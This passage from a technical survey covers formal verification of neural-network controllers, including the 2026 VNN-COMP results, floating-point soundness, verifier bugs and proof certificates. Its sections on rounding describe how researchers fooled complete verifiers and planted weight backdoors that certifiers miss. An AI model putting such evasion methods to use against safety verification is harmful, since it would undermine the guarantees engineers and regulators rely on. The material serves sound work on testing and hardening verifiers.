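| no limit | 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Ferlez and Shoukry prove the same kind of result for two-level lattice networks, which combine linear functions by taking minima and then maxima. For a linear plant, their method can also check whether a polytope is invariant, because the next state is affine in each region too. But a lattice network may need exponentially more neurons than a deep network that computes the same function, so converting a deep controller to this form could cancel the gain.

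Depth weakens the result. According to Froese and colleagues, a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons can have on the order of $n^{hd}$ regions. An ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, could have about $50^{30} \approx 10^{51}$ regions. They also prove that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time, no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case than listing the regions. If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

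Practical results are consistent with the idea that networks with few inputs are easier to verify. The 2026 verification competition included 32 lattice networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, and the leading tools decided every query. Another benchmark combines a network that generates camera images of a vehicle with one that uses those images to estimate the vehicle's distance. These combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the two best tools decided 20 of 21 queries.

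Verifying a camera-based controller becomes tractable when a generator network produces the controller's input images from a few numbers. For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, these are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Ladner and colleagues report that eight tools decided all 60 queries about this system with sound methods, proving 59 of them. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

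### Unstable neurons, region size and horizon

A solver needs to branch only on unstable neurons, and their number depends on how the network represents its function. On $[-1, 1]$, both neurons of the worked controller are stable and the command is $-x$. The two-neuron network $\text{ReLU}(-x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$ gives the same commands, but both of its neurons are unstable. At $x = 0$, the triangle relaxation of this network allows a command of 0.5, although the true command is 0.

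The program ReluSplitter uses this effect to generate test problems. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network's function stays the same. On a 2026 benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, the tools α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 queries, while SuperSimple, which does not branch, decided 52.

The size of the input region matters largely because it determines which neurons are unstable. Katz and colleagues measured this on one ACAS Xu network. They picked several encounters and tried to prove that the advisory stays the same when each input changes by at most $\delta$. For two of the encounters, Reluplex took these times in seconds:

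| Largest change δ | Encounter A | Encounter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6, proved | 57, proved |
| 0.025 | 221, proved | 609, proved |
| 0.05 | 1,331, proved | 24, violated |
| 0.075 | 4,344, proved | 239, violated |
| 0.1 | 14,560, proved | 135, violated |

For encounter A, a tenfold increase in $\delta$ multiplied the time by about 2,400. In a small enough region, every neuron is stable and a single linear program can settle the query. A larger region can also be easier to check. For encounter B, the slowest query covered the largest region without a counterexample. With $\delta$ doubled, Reluplex found a counterexample in 24 seconds.

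Each additional time step adds another copy of the controller, and so another set of layers. The exponent in Froese and colleagues' bound therefore grows in proportion to the horizon. This bound can be far too pessimistic for a particular loop. Nine steps of the worked system need 18 binary variables, which have 262,144 possible patterns, but only 19 occur. The closed loop preserves the order of states, so each of the 18 neurons switches at a single starting state, and these 18 points divide the line into 19 pieces. A solver has to find this structure through its bounds. When the bounds are loose, even short horizons are slow to solve, as in Sosnin and Tsay's four-step problems.

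Comparing two networks is similarly hard, because the query contains the neurons of both. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove only for small networks that similar inputs always give similar outputs, since this property requires two copies of the network and covers the whole input space. The 2026 competition had 50 queries about pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN decided all 50, PyRAT decided 40 and Vibecheck decided 38, although PyRAT and Vibecheck decided every query about the single networks.

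### The 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP competition is the best source for what current tools can do within a fixed time. A benchmark's proposer sets a time limit for each query, and these limits normally total at most six hours per benchmark. The organisers run every tool on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and one A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the other three used one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Developers may tune their tools, so an ordinary user may get worse results.

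A correct verdict earns the same points however long it takes within the limit. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, which stops a benchmark with a thousand queries from dominating the ranking. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries. This table gives the number of queries that selected tools decided, with a dash where a tool decided none or did not take part:

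| Tool | Place | ACAS Xu (186) | Lyapunov (80) | Cersyve (12) | Main track (3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 186 | 80 | 12 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 186 | 80 | 12 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 186 | 8 | 11 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 183 | – | 12 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 5 | 177 | 9 | 5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 6 | 184 | – | 11 | 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 92 | – | 6 | 1,551 |
| nnenum | 11 | 183 | – | 3 | 1,378 |

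ACAS Xu, the standard test case, no longer separates the best tools. Three of them decided all 186 queries, proving 139 and refuting 47, within a limit of 116 seconds per query. The original runs took from seconds to days. PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the first 42 queries, all of which hold. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but GPUs cannot be the main reason, since nnenum decided 183 queries without one. SuperSimple decided half the queries without branching.

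**Lyapunov stability.** These queries concern a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. A ReLU network approximates its dynamics, and the tool has to verify the Lyapunov conditions in a ring between two level sets of $V$. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both decided all 80 queries, proving 68 and refuting 12, within time limits that averaged less than 30 seconds. No other tool completed a proof, though PyRAT and NNV found some of the counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed this benchmark, which may have given their tool an advantage, but Vibecheck matched its result.

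**Cersyve.** These 12 queries test learned safe sets like those Yang and colleagues train. Each network combines the controller, the plant and the function that describes the set, and has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The input region is the entire bounded state space, so the tools cannot rely on a small region to make neurons stable. Three tools decided all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six, with about a minute and a half for each. SuperSimple found all six counterexamples but proved none of the other six queries, which suggests that proofs of this kind require branching.

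The Lyapunov and Cersyve results are the most relevant to control because each proof covers the modelled closed loop for unlimited time. They also show that such proofs can currently handle up to six state variables and a few thousand parameters in under two minutes.

### Why a larger network can be easier

The competition included 18 queries about VGGNet-16, the image classifier with 138 million parameters. The property in each query is that the classification stays the same under small changes to an image, which can affect anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each.

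A small change to an image moves each pre-activation only slightly, so most neurons stay on or stay off. These stable neurons are affine, so bound propagation loses no precision on them. The parameters require only multiplications and additions, which a GPU performs quickly. The slow part of verification is the search over on/off patterns, which involves only the few neurons whose pre-activations are close to zero.

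Tools left more queries undecided on much smaller image networks. On two networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, no tool decided more than 160 of 200 queries. Part of the difference comes from the choice of queries and the time limits. This benchmark excluded queries that simple bound propagation could prove, and allowed 100 seconds per query, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGGNet-16.

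Timeouts are also common for networks that engineers have trained specifically to be verifiable. Certified training adjusts the weights to improve the bounds that a verifier can prove, as well as the accuracy. Kaulen, who proposed a benchmark of such networks, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Width | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
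|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Overall, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5 per cent) timed out. Because of the timeouts, it is unclear which of the first two networks is more robust. The wide network has fewer proofs, but if all its undecided images were robust, its total would be 74.6 per cent, compared with at most 72.6 per cent for the normal one.

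The networks trained for changes of 8/255 had the fewest timeouts, even though their input regions were the largest. Training for larger changes probably makes more neurons stable. These networks are also much less accurate, and an engineer who designs a controller for verification may face the same trade-off between performance and ease of proof.

For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these queries, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN decided 38 within six minutes each, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

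### What the ranking shows about SMT and MILP

No pure SMT solver or tool based on a plain MILP encoding entered the 2026 competition. NeuralSAT is the closest to an SMT solver, since it learns clauses in the DPLL(T) framework, but it computes its bounds by propagation on a GPU. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both include a MILP solver. Ladner and colleagues conclude, as they did the year before, that the best tools combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. The absence of pure solvers suggests that their developers did not expect to win, but it does not show how far behind these solvers are.

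The comparison with 2025 is limited because the contest has changed. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, while the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both times, and PyRAT, which moved from a CPU machine to one with a GPU, came third both times. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth and CORA from fourth to sixth. The two reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so its fall probably reflects stronger rivals, new benchmarks and penalties for wrong answers. Total scores depend on which benchmarks the entrants select, and the organisers are considering a fixed set to track progress from year to year.

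The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, using mostly the Opus 4.8 model. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation, zonotopes and MILP, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. It decided only 56 fewer queries in the main track than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research. Building a competitive verifier therefore no longer requires a large team or a long time, at least for developers who already know the field well.

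The ranking is a poor guide to choosing a tool for a very small controller, because many of the benchmarks are image networks with thousands of inputs, where a GPU helps most. For controllers as small as those Sosnin and Tsay studied, linear programs and a general-purpose MILP solver may be the better choice.

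## What a proof guarantees about the deployed controller

When a sound verifier returns "proved" for a controller, the network's output, computed without rounding, meets the output condition for every real vector in the input region. A closed-loop proof adds the plant's equations and covers every trajectory of the modelled system, either for a stated period or indefinitely. The deployed controller is a program that rounds its results, reads imperfect sensors and drives a machine that the equations only approximate. Whether the guarantee holds for the machine depends on how much these differences matter and on whether the verifier contains bugs.

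### Proof and sampling

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to obtain. Suppose an engineer draws $N$ starting states at random, simulates each one and sees no failure. If a random start failed with probability $p$, all $N$ runs would succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. This is below 1 per cent once $p$ exceeds about $4.6/N$, so the engineer can state with 99 per cent confidence that $p$ is no larger than that. If 1.5 million random encounters all ended safely, this bound would be about 3 in a million. The calculation does not depend on the size of the network, so the method works for controllers far too large for any exact solver.

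In the worked system, if the engineer draws starts uniformly from $[-5.001, 5.001]$, about one in 5,000 lies beyond $\pm 5$ and eventually hits the stop. A thousand random starts have an 82 per cent chance of missing all of these, whereas an exact solver that checks the interval for invariance returns a counterexample. The failure rate also applies only to the distribution that the engineer sampled. If a steady load keeps pushing the machine towards one end of its range, states that were rare in simulation become common in service. A proof covers every state in the region, regardless of how often each occurs, but it does not cover states outside the region.

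Conformal prediction, a more refined statistical method, can bound the controller's command. An engineer runs the controller on 999 random states and sorts the resulting commands. The command at one more random state is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so the probability that it exceeds the 990th smallest of the original commands is at most 1 per cent. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV and n2v, two tools in the 2026 competition, both offer conformal methods, and NNV's can handle larger networks than its exact analysis can. SobolBox, another entrant, reports a query as unsatisfiable when its samples and local searches find no violation, and its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound. An engineer therefore needs to know which method a tool used before relying on an "unsatisfiable" result.

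### Rounding in the deployed program

In exact arithmetic, $[-5, 5]$ is invariant for the worked system, because the state 5 moves to $1.2 \times 5 - 1 = 5$. But no binary floating-point number equals 1.2, and the nearest 32-bit number is about 1.2000000477. With this coefficient and otherwise exact arithmetic, the state 5 moves to 5.00000024 and passes the stop at 10 on the 84th step. If the program also rounds the product to 32 bits, the state stays at 5, because the product lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers and the standard rounding rule gives 6. The smaller interval $[-4.9, 4.9]$ is invariant in all three cases, since its margin of 0.02 is more than 80,000 times the error from rounding the coefficient.

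A complete verifier can find the exact point at which a property stops holding, and close to that point rounding decides the outcome. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to refute robustness claims by MIPVerify, the MILP-based verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They worked with image classifiers and searched for a counterexample in three steps:

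1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that small changes leave its classification the same.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the classifier closest to a different answer.
3. Add random changes of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel until the actual program gives a different answer.

The third step works because rounding errors vary erratically from one input to the next, even when no neuron switches on or off. Jia and Rinard ran the search on several CPU and GPU implementations of the same convolutional layers, and each had its own pattern of errors. An input that violates the proved property on one processor may therefore satisfy it on another.

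The order of additions alone can change a result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $16{,}777{,}216 + 1$ rounds back to $16{,}777{,}216$. A program that computes

$$16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216$$

from left to right gets 0, and one that subtracts the large numbers first gets 1. A careful verifier encloses the true value, 1, in its bounds, and the deployed program may still output 0. Bounds that always contain the real-number result do not necessarily contain the floating-point result.

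Someone who controls the weights can use such a sum as a hidden switch that changes the network's behaviour. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Banhelyi and colleagues built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from the value that MIPVerify computed. They also showed how to add a backdoor to any network so that the verifier misses it. Changing the weights by very small random amounts defeats their attack, but they expect that others are possible.

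Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much rounding matters for a network that nobody has manipulated. The test used an incomplete verifier that relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. If a classifier's top score leads by more than $L\varepsilon$, no change to the input of size $\varepsilon$ or less can alter the answer. The verifier calculates in exact fractions and has a formal correctness proof, so only the network's rounding could make its verdicts wrong.

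On three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, Murray's search found false certificates only for input changes between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. It found none at the sizes that matter in practice, 0.141 to 0.3. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at changes of up to $9 \times 10^{-3}$, which is a concern for controllers on very small processors.

The results were different when the weights were manipulated. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. For the other two classifiers, at least 204 and 370 certificates were false.

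The same trick breaks the worked controller. Suppose another ReLU neuron adds 10,000,000 to the command and the output layer subtracts it again. The function is unchanged in exact arithmetic, so an exact verifier still proves convergence. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, numbers of that size have no fractional part, so a command of $-0.4$ becomes 0. The state then grows from 0.4 to 0.48 and 0.576 before the controller reacts with a full $-1$, and the system never settles.

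Such tricks pose little risk to an engineer who trains a controller and inspects its weights, but they do threaten a buyer who accepts a supplier's network because it comes with a proof. In both cases, the remedy is to bound the rounding error and require a larger margin. On $[-2, 2]$, the original worked controller needs four additions or subtractions on numbers no larger than 3 in magnitude. Each rounding has a relative error of at most $2^{-24}$, so the command is off by less than $10^{-6}$, far below its margin of 0.1. Murray's own certifier does the same for whole networks, in milliseconds per input, by requiring the top score to lead by $L\varepsilon$ plus a proven bound on the rounding error. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof.

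Another approach is to verify the program code instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight general program verifiers performed on 912 such queries. In their basic configuration, none proved more than 76 properties. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo gave ten false proofs. Such tools are currently a poor substitute for specialised verifiers.

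Integer arithmetic removes much of the difficulty because the result of each operation is unambiguous. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks for this reason. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, describes how to encode the bit-level behaviour of such a network for a MILP solver, so that the proof also covers rounding.

### Rounding inside the verifier

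Most SMT-based network verifiers and nearly all MILP solvers also introduce rounding errors, because they use floating point instead of exact arithmetic, which is slow. By default, Gurobi allows a constraint to be violated by up to $10^{-6}$ and a binary variable to differ from 0 or 1 by up to $10^{-5}$. With a big-M constant of 1,000,000, a neuron whose binary variable is $10^{-5}$ instead of 0 may output 10 while the solver treats it as off. This particular error only enlarges the set of behaviours, so it can produce a false counterexample but not a false proof.

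An error can produce a false proof if it hides a real violation. A neuron bound may be slightly too narrow and exclude real states, or the solver may discard part of the search because it computed too low an upper bound there. A user can also misread a correct result. Gurobi normally stops when the gap between the incumbent, the best solution found so far, and the upper bound is below 0.01 per cent, so it may report a largest command of 1.0999 although some state gives 1.1. Comparing the upper bound with the threshold avoids this mistake.

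Some tools guard against these errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers state that this makes it sound under floating point when it runs on a CPU. Exact MILP solvers also exist, but Jia and Rinard note that their performance is limited and that nobody had applied them to neural networks.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier can implement a sound algorithm incorrectly, and competitions do not always expose the error. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proving every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool could refute any of these results, but they later turned out to be unsound.

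In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have known counterexamples, so that verifiers could be tested without comparing them with one another. They trained each network to give a wrong answer at a few chosen inputs and a correct answer at any nearby input that a gradient search could find. The counterexamples typically lay within a thousandth of a unit of the boundary between right and wrong answers, which made them hard to find. Zhou and colleagues then ran much stronger searches and kept only the 206 counterexamples, across 26 networks, that these searches missed.

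A verifier that reports "proved" for one of these queries must be wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported "proved" on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small windows of an image with their averages. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which handled average pooling as if neighbouring windows never overlapped. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 19 of 20 queries about vision transformers and 10 of 18 about tanh networks. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to Gurobi but have not found the cause.

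None of the tools gave a false proof for a fully connected ReLU network, the usual type for a small controller. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because those tests contained only 31 planted counterexamples. The shared library also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

Kaulen and colleagues report that every query in the SoundnessBench set had a counterexample in the 2025 competition, so any "proved" verdict pointed to a bug. The benchmark's original design also includes ordinary queries so that developers cannot assume every query has a counterexample.

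The 2026 competition also changed how it checks counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that violated the query's constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the region, and both verdicts might count as correct. Now the input must satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the threshold by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the input still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof. In the worked example, the command at $x = -2$ is exactly 1, so for a query about whether the command can reach 1.00005, this state misses the threshold by 0.00005 and is within that margin.

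Ladner and colleagues report each tool's incorrect results on the 3,373 queries of the main track. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. The other five tools had none. These totals combine false proofs with violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer found a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples, which probably explains much of its total. Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding agent, had no incorrect results, but the history of the other tools shows that a clean record may only mean that no query has yet triggered a bug.

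### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can spare its users much of this trust by writing down its proof for a separate program to check. The record follows the search. A proof tree contains every case split, and each leaf holds a reason why that case contains no counterexample. Within a leaf only linear constraints remain, so the reason can be a set of weights from Farkas' lemma. Write the equations as $Av = 0$ and the bounds as $l \le v \le u$. If weights $w$ turn the equations into a single one, $\sum_i c_i v_i = 0$, and

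$$\sum_{c_i > 0} c_i u_i + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i l_i \;<\; 0,$$

then the left side of the combined equation is always negative and cannot be zero, so the case is impossible.

The proof that the worked command $y$ never reaches 1.1 needs only one split, on neuron 2. Let $c_1 = a_1 - z_1$ and $c_2 = a_2 - z_2$ be the differences that Marabou introduces. Neither is ever negative, and $c_2 = 0$ when neuron 2 is on. The two leaves are:

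| Neuron 2 | Combined equation | Bounds | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | y + a₁ − a₂ = 1 | y ≥ 1.1, a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≤ 0 | left side is at least 1.1 |
| on | y + c₁ − c₂ = −1 | y ≥ 1.1, c₁ ≥ 0, c₂ ≤ 0 | left side is at least 1.1 |

The "off" equation is the output layer. The "on" equation is a sum of the output layer, the two pre-activation equations and the definitions of $c_1$ and $c_2$, each weighted by $1$ or $-1$. A checker recomputes both sums in exact fractions and confirms that "on" and "off" cover every case, so the proof's validity does not depend on how the solver found the weights or whether it rounded along the way.

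Real proofs also contain lemmas, the bounds that the verifier derived during the search, and each lemma needs its own proof. Many are unnecessary. When neuron 2 is on, for example, a solver would derive $x \ge 1$ and then $a_1 \ge 2$, but neither leaf above uses these bounds. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes such lemmas by tracing back from each leaf to the bounds that its contradiction needs. It also drops a lemma if the contradiction still holds with the original, weaker bound. In the "on" leaf, the left side exceeds the right by 2.1, so a lemma that contributed 0.5 to this excess could be dropped.

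The table gives averages for the ACAS Xu queries that Marabou settled both with and without minimisation. The time to verify covers 82 proved properties and 39 counterexamples, and the other two rows cover only the proved properties:

| | Without minimisation | With minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas and leaves in the proof | 302,021 | 52,890 |
| Time to verify (s) | 266 | 295 |
| Time to check the proof (s) | 66 | 8 |

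Memory was the greater obstacle. Without minimisation, 57 of 180 queries exceeded the 16 GB memory limit. Tracing dependencies alone eliminated these failures and raised the number of properties proved from 82 to 107, although 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

The checker has to be more trustworthy than the verifier. PICID, the solver that learns clauses from its proofs, writes them in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An existing program called Carcara can then check them with exact arithmetic. Carcara has no formal correctness proof, but it is much smaller than PICID and other people wrote it. Isac and colleagues compared the results on 180 ACAS Xu queries with those of NeuralSAT, which has its own proof format and a checker that uses floating point:

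| | PICID | PICID, 16 cores | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties proved | 95 | 110 | 135 |
| Proofs that passed the check | 94 | 98 | 58 |
| Average time to check a proof (s) | 503 | 1,014 | 2,816 |

NeuralSAT proved the most properties but ended up with fewer checked proofs than the slower verifier, because it produced no proof for 55 of those properties and 22 checks ran out of time or memory. An engineer who needs evidence that others can examine may therefore prefer the slower verifier.

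Over 99 per cent of PICID's proofs across four benchmarks were valid, but on Cersyve, the benchmark about learned safe regions for controllers, only five of eight passed completely. The proof checker Carcara rejected two, and the other contained holes, which are steps that PICID marks as unproved when its own check fails. In one Cersyve query, PICID reported the property as proved, but Marabou found a counterexample. The holes showed which parts of the search could contain the error, while without a proof users would have known only that the two tools disagreed.

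Even with a certificate, some steps must be taken on trust. PICID simplifies each query before the search, and its proofs do not cover this step. Researchers have formally verified one proof checker for neural networks, but it does not support common optimisations and works only on small networks. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) suggest making proofs smaller by replacing the network with a smaller one that permits every behaviour of the original and more. One part of the certificate then covers the smaller network, and another shows that its behaviours include those of the original. They had not yet measured how well this works. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

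### When the model or the specification is wrong

A proof may not hold for the real plant if the plant model is inaccurate. If the worked plant's growth factor is $g$ instead of 1.2, the interval $[-c, c]$ with $c \ge 1$ is invariant exactly when $c \le 1/(g-1)$. The guarantee for $[-4.9, 4.9]$ therefore fails once $g$ exceeds about 1.204, which is a third of a per cent above the modelled value. The interval $[-4, 4]$ remains invariant for any factor up to 1.25. An engineer can account for model error in the query by letting $g$ range from, say, 1.15 to 1.25. For any given state, the next state depends linearly on $g$, so checking both ends of the range is enough.

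Sensor noise can be added to the query in the same way, as an extra input $e$ that the solver may choose. If the controller measures $x + e$ with $|e| \le 0.2$, the interval $[-4, 4]$ remains invariant, because the command is still $-1$ at $x = 4$. But the proof can no longer show that the state converges to zero, only that it approaches $[-0.25, 0.25]$, because the next state near the target is $0.2x - e$.

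Effects that nobody included in the model do more damage. Suppose the command arrives one step late. Between $-1$ and $1$ the system then follows

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

The roots of $\lambda^2 - 1.2\lambda + 1 = 0$ have magnitude exactly 1, so the state oscillates without decaying. The original stability proof is still correct, but it applies to a system with no delay.

The input region is hard to define for a controller that uses a camera, because nobody has a formula for all the images the camera could capture of a runway in rain, glare or darkness. A proof may cover every change of up to one brightness level per pixel in a given photograph, but it does not cover a smear on the lens, which changes a few pixels by far more. Generator networks, such as those in the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, give a more realistic set of images, but the guarantee then depends on how closely those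 images match real ones.

A specification can also leave out what the controller is meant to do. A network that always outputs zero satisfies $u(x) < 1.1$ but lets the machine run into its stop. Mistakes in the query are just as easy to overlook. If someone types the region as $2 \le x \le -2$, it contains no states, so the verifier correctly reports no counterexample. If the network takes scaled inputs but the query uses feet, the proof covers the wrong states. A useful precaution is to run a query that should have a counterexample, such as the worked query with a threshold of 0.9, and check that the tool finds one.

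Runtime monitors can catch some of these failures. The proof for $[-4, 4]$ with $V(x) = |x|$ tolerates an outside push of up to 0.2 per step, and a monitor can check this limit by comparing each measured state with the model's prediction. If the model predicts 3.8 and the machine is at 4.1, the push was 0.3 and the proof no longer applies. If the push was a single event, a fallback controller can still bring the state back with the strongest command, which works from anywhere below 5 but not from 5.5. A monitor therefore needs a region in which the fallback provably works, and the fallback also needs a plant model.

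### What aviation regulators accept

The US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept the standard DO-178C as a basis for approving airborne software. Its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows a proof to replace some tests if the applicant justifies the method and its assumptions. If the verifier's output replaces a required check, the applicant normally has to qualify the verifier as well. Proof certificates could make this easier, since the applicant might be able to qualify the small program that checks them instead of a large solver that changes often.

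Neural networks fit DO-178C poorly because the standard expects developers to trace code back to requirements, and no requirement corresponds to an individual weight. EASA has therefore worked on separate guidance. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), a study by EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, examines the use of proofs. The networks in a related benchmark predict when a component will need maintenance, a much less critical task than flying. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning treats formal methods as one kind of evidence, alongside data management, testing and monitoring. It covers only systems that assist people or work with them, so a neural controller that flies an aircraft without human oversight is outside its scope, even if properties of the controller have been proved.

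### Proofs for general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to far more capable AI systems. The scheme needs a model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate, which may only bound the probability of harm. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody can model people, biology or whole societies accurately enough for a proof to hold in the real world. Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can include its own uncertainty and can be useful without describing everything. Experience with controllers supports both sides. A range for the growth factor or the sensor noise is the kind of cautious model Ammann has in mind,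 and it works when engineers know which quantities are uncertain and by how much. The unmodelled delay shows how a proof can fail when engineers lack that knowledge, and faster solvers or AI-written proofs would not have revealed the delay. The proposal therefore looks most credible for narrow systems with well-understood physics, such as a power grid or a vehicle. Dickson's objection still holds for an AI system that acts freely among people, because the model and the specification are missing.
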